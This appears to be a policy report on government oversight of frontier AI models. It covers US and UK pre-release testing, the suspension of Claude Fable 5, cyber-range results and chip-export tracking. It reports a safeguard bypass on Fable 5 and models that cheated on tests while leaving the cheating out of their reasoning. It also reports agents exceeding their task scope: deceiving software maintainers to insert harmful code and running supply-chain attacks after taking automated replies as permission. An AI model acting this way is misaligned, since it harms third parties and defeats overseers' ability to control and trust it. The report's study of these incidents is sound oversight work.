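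Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel since.

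The analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face fits Triolo's description but probably did not do enough harm to fit Chan's.

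Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. China's four-hour rule may not apply to a lab whose model misbehaves in a test, and California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Either government could therefore comply fully with the agreement and still not report an incident, because its own developers had not told it.

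## US government testing of models before release

US officials test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, unlike in China, where testing is part of the approval a company needs to launch a chatbot. The US agreements date from August 2024, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second, partly classified layer of review. No law requires developers to take part, but ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had just released. Since then, it has been less clear how freely a company can refuse.

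### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI, the government's testing centre, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after release, do joint research on risks and give the companies feedback. Later that year it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

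The Trump administration kept the centre but changed its focus. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). A month later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and used it to test for existential risk (FedScoop's *Kratsios*). His remarks suggest the administration cared more about what people could do with a model than whether a model might escape its developer's control.

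On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the terms. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could write one. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities.

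By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not released. NIST did not name the unreleased models, and the developers chose which ones to share.

The announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no deadline for handing over a model, no duty to act on the findings, and no penalty for withholding a model. The agreements may be more specific, but they do not appear to be public. Meta was not among the five companies.

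### The order of 2 June 2026, step by step

Trump cancelled a first signing of the order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The original draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced this to 30 days. It gave three agencies 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian ones.

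The agencies' first task was to develop a classified measure of models' skill at cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test questions and foreign governments from learning which abilities worry the NSA most, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

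The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the system, through the director of NIST. The definition covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

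Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The 30 days are counted back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release date that press reports usually cite. For a model due to reach its first partners on 1 April 2027 and the public on 1 May, the government's access could start on 2 March, 60 days before the public release. A developer could give officials only one day and still comply with the order. If a developer never planned to release its model, there would be no date to count back from.

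The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic had similarly given Mythos Preview to a group of partners in April, before any wider release. Government involvement gives officials a say in which companies get a head start, including foreign ones. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Washington had objected to partners it considered too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. European officials complained of depending on decisions in Washington, which has also sought to withhold models from Britain.

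The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models. That reading of the order is correct, but the clause limits only that section and leaves the government's other powers, including export controls, unchanged.

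### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. On the day of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text.

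Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from the order, which said what the framework should cover. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House has kept secret the criteria for covered models and the method for assessing models' cyber skills, sharing them only with developers and researchers who need them. An official told Axios that the White House can withhold information even if it isn't classified, according to tportal.

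The results are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the reviews, or even say whether they took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios, calling the process "productive". The number of models the NSA has designated, if any, is not public.

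There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the procedure. Publishing how long officials usually have a model, who may see its weights, and what happens when a developer disputes a finding would not help an attacker. Companies that were not briefed also need to know the rules to decide whether to take part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework, but officials have so far refused.

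### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations together spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

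On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Export-control law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even within the United States, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

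The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic, the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. If this is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The government has not published its own analysis, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

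Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The government's tests before launch did not settle whether Fable 5 could stay on the market, and officials later acted on a report from another company. It is not public what the government's testers had concluded about Fable before 9 June, or whether anyone asked them before sending the directive. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards afterwards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

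### Whether a developer can refuse

Lawyers expected the order to have more force than its wording suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

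The government's conduct in June made refusal look riskier. At the White House's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Four days later he announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the president's order disclaims any licensing requirement. Semafor saw Lutnick's letter as the beginnings of a regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

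The administration describes its approach as cooperation. The order describes working "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects burdensome regulation. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the department had worked diligently over just two weeks to keep America in the lead while safeguarding its security. On this account, the suspension was a short response to a specific concern about two models, and it ended once officials were satisfied. Later events give this view some support. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September after submitting it for review, and there is no public sign that the government delayed its release.

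Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model impossible to trick. This is a strong argument against the June directive. Demanding perfect safeguards after release also gives developers less reason to cooperate before it, since a developer can spend weeks with official testers and still lose its product three days after launch.

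Some officials and advisers worried more about delay than about secrecy. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could hinder innovation.

Developers are legally free to refuse testing, but a company whose model already worries officials has good reason not to. A developer of less capable models probably has more freedom, because the government has less reason to use export controls against it. There appears to be no public case of a leading developer refusing a review, releasing a model as capable as Mythos and suffering no consequences. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that testing is voluntary in practice.

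This pressure has already led Anthropic to make promises that go beyond the order. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company committed to give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its misuse reports with them before publication. Some of these commitments continued existing practice, and none is a legal duty.

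### CAISI's budget, directors and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. This limits how many experts it can hire and how much computing power it can buy to run large models for long periods. As part of its June offer, Anthropic promised to fill that gap with computing power for government testing and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. This may improve the tests, since the company's engineers know how to get the most out of the model, but it also makes the evaluators partly dependent on the company they are evaluating.

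The centre has had trouble keeping a director. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign in April 2026, days after he started the job. Some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. As of November, the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

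In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, the Journal's sources said. The officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing and that the order had assigned CAISI's work to a new group. OpenAI defended the centre and asked for it to get more resources. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

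The framework was finished in August, but in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. CAISI continued to test models internally, so officials may know as much as they did before, but the public can no longer compare a company's claims with CAISI's own findings. For example, people outside the government know of CAISI's praise for Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic.

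Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre has an informal reporting line to the White House. The AP does not name the office involved, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, which would give the centre's staff more capacity to find problems but less freedom to report them.

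Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over concerns such as privacy and civil rights. The administration can reasonably withhold details of cyber capabilities, because a detailed public report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But that does not explain why the government's testing centre could not publish a short summary or a list of the models it had tested.

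The centre's role is also unclear. The White House accord of September encourages the largest companies to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders to run them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what government testing is for in that case.

### What a test before release can and cannot show

Government testers usually want to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. To learn what it can do, they need a version with few or no safeguards. They can ask it to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, or to solve the laboratory problems that someone making a biological weapon would face, and compare the results with those of earlier models. To test the safeguards, they try to get the version meant for customers to do the same things.

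A model that does well on a test of a dangerous skill has that skill. A poor result is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because better prompts or tools might have drawn out more. Likewise, failing to get past a model's safeguards is weaker evidence about them than succeeding. The Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's protections despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Results also apply only to the version that officials tested, and developers keep changing their models and filters up to and after release, as Anthropic did with its new classifier.

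Tests of single answers also miss much of what happens when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person's help. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

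Testing a model also does not show how well its developer controls it. Officials could have learned from a good cyber test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model was able to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI's sandbox would fail to contain it.

The timing of the tests leaves another gap. If officials had access to Astra for the full 30 days before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, their access started on 4 August. By then OpenAI had trained the model and begun the internal work that it partly paused a few days later.

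## What the UK AI Security Institute sees when it tests models

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to its list of publications. OpenAI and Anthropic work with it voluntarily, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Since June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, much of what the public has learned from government testing has come from Britain. In July, for example, UK AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had conducted jointly with CAISI.

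### How deep a tester's access can go

Testers with "access" to a model may be looking at very different things. The most limited access is to the public product, which any government can test without asking the developer, but only after release. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model combined with an interface, safety filters and other software. Someone who tests only the system can't easily tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a filter.

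UK AISI has also had access to several leading models with their safeguards switched off. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers "as a trusted testing partner", and that customers cannot buy the models in this form. Classifiers are separate from the model, so disabling them does not remove any refusals the model learned in training. Removing those as well requires a "helpful-only" version of the model.

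A tester may also get the model's written reasoning. UK AISI evidently had this for GPT-6 Astra, because it reported what the model wrote to itself before acting. But when UK AISI looked for cheating in its own tests, models often left it out of their reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In some runs a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Reading the reasoning may therefore tell officials less about each new model.

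Access to checkpoints of an unfinished model gives testers more time and lets them see when a skill appeared. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

The deepest level of access is to information about the developer: what it trained the model on, what its own tests found and how staff use the model. UK AISI has learned a little about how frontier companies supervise internal use by trying to get past the monitors those companies run on their own models, work it described in July 2026. There is no public sign that it receives lists of training runs or records of what models do inside a company.

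In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group types of access differently. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has "black-box" access, even if the model has no filters and its reasoning is visible. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model and allows the tester to retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access and comprehensive information for models that are a step change in capability. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, seems to qualify, but UK AISI's published work on it appears to rely on black-box access.

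Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or a list of weaknesses in the safeguards, and arranging the access takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as accounts that expire and rooms where auditors read documents on site. That may work for documents, but model weights are harder to protect. A government institute that held a copy would become a target for thieves, so testers would probably have to work on the developer's machines.

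### Days, not weeks

What a tester can do with any of this depends on how much time it has. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the longest outside evaluations last more than 20 working days. The public evidence for Astra is vaguer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said around 9 September that the institute had tested the model "only last week", before public release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so if the remark was literal, UK AISI was still testing within days of the launch. It published its findings on unsanctioned behaviour on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

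Short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long use. Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model acted as intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. A government tester who stops testing before that stage depends on the company to report what happens during it.

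### The network tests

UK AISI has published more about models' hacking skill than about anything else it tests. It measures this skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to get from first look to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

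Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

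CyberScoop later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The second range, which simulates an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence of improvement. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed to solve it. An official who had seen only the first results would have had an outdated picture of the model, even though its name had not changed.

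These tests also help governments estimate how quickly models are improving. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends (UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). A company could calculate this trend for its own models, but UK AISI can run the same tasks on several companies' models.

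The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the institute announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with the other run cut short by an infrastructure fault (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

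There are good reasons to discount the absolute result. A set-up error started the models further inside the network than UK AISI intended, no security staff were there to respond, and the software lacked the latest updates. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists more. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still made no progress, so the comparison between generations is more reliable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of the range, told organisations to reassess their defences when the results came out.

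### Actions nobody asked for

Officials also want to know what a model will do without permission. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests that vary how much freedom a model has and whether it faces replacement. A model may behave better if it knows it is being tested. Souly reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell these scenarios from real use, but other work by the institute shows how hard it is to disguise a test. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified UK AISI by name and inferred who was operating it.

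The clearest evidence on unsanctioned behaviour came by accident. In July UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that agents in 10 runs had taken 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

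Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, in which later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. Some agents also had faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution. UK AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

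The activity had started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, although UK AISI controlled the machines and could read everything the agents did. UK AISI admitted it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the runs within an hour of discovery and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. In this case, a government knew something about a model before its developer did. Anthropic has said it plans to assess the institute's transcripts itself.

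UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no damage. With the cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Clearer instructions about the limits reduced the problem but did not end it. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). The main doubt about the figures is that the model may have recognised the simulation and acted differently as a result.

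By contrast, OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's findings and the institute's could both be true, because a model has much more reason to attack someone during a hard hacking task than during ordinary coding. Astra is also more skilled, so it would finish more of the attacks it started. An official who read only the system card would have missed the more worrying results.

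### Washington's request and its reversal

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, though nobody had confirmed it. In August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times.

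Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested Astra before release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 not long after the institute published its findings about Mythos 5, but there is no evidence of a connection. The restriction covered every foreign organisation, so it seems unlikely to have been a punishment for the institute.

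On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Britain's early access to Astra may be consistent with that policy, since OpenAI had also submitted Astra for American review.

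Seventeen days later the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. According to NDTV Profit, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that depends on another's technology must be realistic about how long any deal will hold.

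A country can reasonably want to fix its own systems before others see a tool that could break them. But the American review can last until a model's first partners receive it, which could leave Britain no time to test before release. That would also hurt the United States, because UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI and its findings have helped American companies strengthen their safeguards.

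The episode showed that British access requires consent from the company and, in practice, from the company's government. Either can withdraw it without breaking a law or giving a reason. De Zoete credits the institute's "trusted relationships" for its access (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*), which has included tests with safeguards off that a legal right to inspect a public product would not necessarily provide. Because access is voluntary, a company can also decide how much to give, for how many days, and whether to mention its next model at all.

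A British law requiring developers to submit models would help with models sold in Britain. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to anyone there. Without American consent, UK AISI could still test public products after release and download open models, whose developers publish their weights. In July it found that the leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, British officials who lost access would have information about half a year out of date.

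## What chips, data centres and electricity demand reveal

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a very large building and as much electricity as a city uses. A government can look for all three without the lab's consent, which it needs to test an unreleased model. But the records are spread across many offices, and most describe the equipment rather than what it is doing.

| Signal | Who holds it in the United States | When it arrives | What it measures |
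|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences and filings | BIS, the export-control bureau; customs and the Census Bureau also see filings | Before the chips leave the country | Chips sent abroad, and to whom |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments and state environmental agencies | Months or years before a site opens | Planned buildings, generators and turbines |
| Grid-connection requests | Grid operators and utilities | Often years before a site opens | The power a project asks for |
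| Satellite images | Image companies, and governments with their own satellites | Within days | Buildings, cooling units and power equipment |
| Energy surveys | The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy-statistics agency | A year or more after the electricity was used | Total consumption by type of building |

Energy surveys are the least useful source for tracking a particular developer. The federal survey of commercial buildings takes place only every several years, and the agency that runs it publishes totals, not figures for named sites.

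### Chip sales and the Megaspeed affair

Export records are the closest thing the US government has to a register of AI chips, but they omit chips that stay in the country. An exporter must file the details of a shipment before it leaves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that these filings and the licence applications show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, but a group of pre-approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

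An export licence does not prove that a sale took place. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites House records showing that American chipmakers received approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that in February 2026, two months after President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a senior Commerce official testified that Nvidia had not sold any there.

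Officials know much less once chips are resold. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others go through server builders and distributors to a large network of small resellers. Under American rules, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them.

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, shows how little such records can establish. In June 2025 a Commerce official and Singapore police questioned its chair, Alice Huang, about whether the company had sent chips meant for Malaysia to China. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on an internal block list that summer. But a New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, reported that shipping records show more than $800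 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed over the next eight months.

In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate an allegation that chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to be serving customers in China remotely (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025; Cherney, Reuters). He relied on a newspaper report.

Nvidia first said that all the hardware was where it should be, then revised this after questions about discrepancies in Megaspeed's data centres. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips. On 1 December he told a House committee under oath that he did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the committee's summary in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*.

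Two days later he told senators that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. He also said that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let them look inside some boxes of uninstalled chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion*. The Commerce and Justice departments are conducting a criminal investigation, and Washington has blacklisted the company. Congress is also still pursuing the matter, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Eighteen months after officials first questioned Megaspeed's chair, nobody appears to have published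 a reliable count of its chips and where they are.

Remote use of chips may be harder to deal with than missing chips. A chip can be exactly where its export filing says and still be training a model for a company in China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The November rule requiring exporters to obtain information on a data centre's customers is aimed at this problem but is too recent to judge.

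### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too labour-intensive to be routine. A determined smuggler can also deceive an inspector. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies carrying manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work.

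Video inspections cost less, but a company can stage them or fake the video with AI. Another idea is to ask a buyer at short notice to return particular chips. A buyer who had secretly sold them could not do so.

The most promising method for routinely checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence of the chip's location as long as nobody has extracted the key. A slow reply could mean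 that the chip has moved or that the connection is bad.

Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce these delay checks within about a year, but export enforcers do not use them yet. Nvidia has said it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. Neither would have settled the Megaspeed case, because delay checks do not work on chips still in boxes and do not show who is using chips that are switched on.

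### Permits and the Texas grid queue

Permits are often the earliest public sign of an American data centre. Backup diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so the builder normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may name the owner and show the address, number of buildings and capacity of each generator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, uses these documents to estimate how much power a site will need. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that plans change, that some local governments do not publish permits online, and that the largest sites increasingly have backup capacity well below the power they use.

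A state's permits also cover only what is built in that state. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The company put gas turbines to power it just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 cooling units at the site but could see neither turbines nor a substation. An official who looked only at Tennessee's permits could also have missed the power source.

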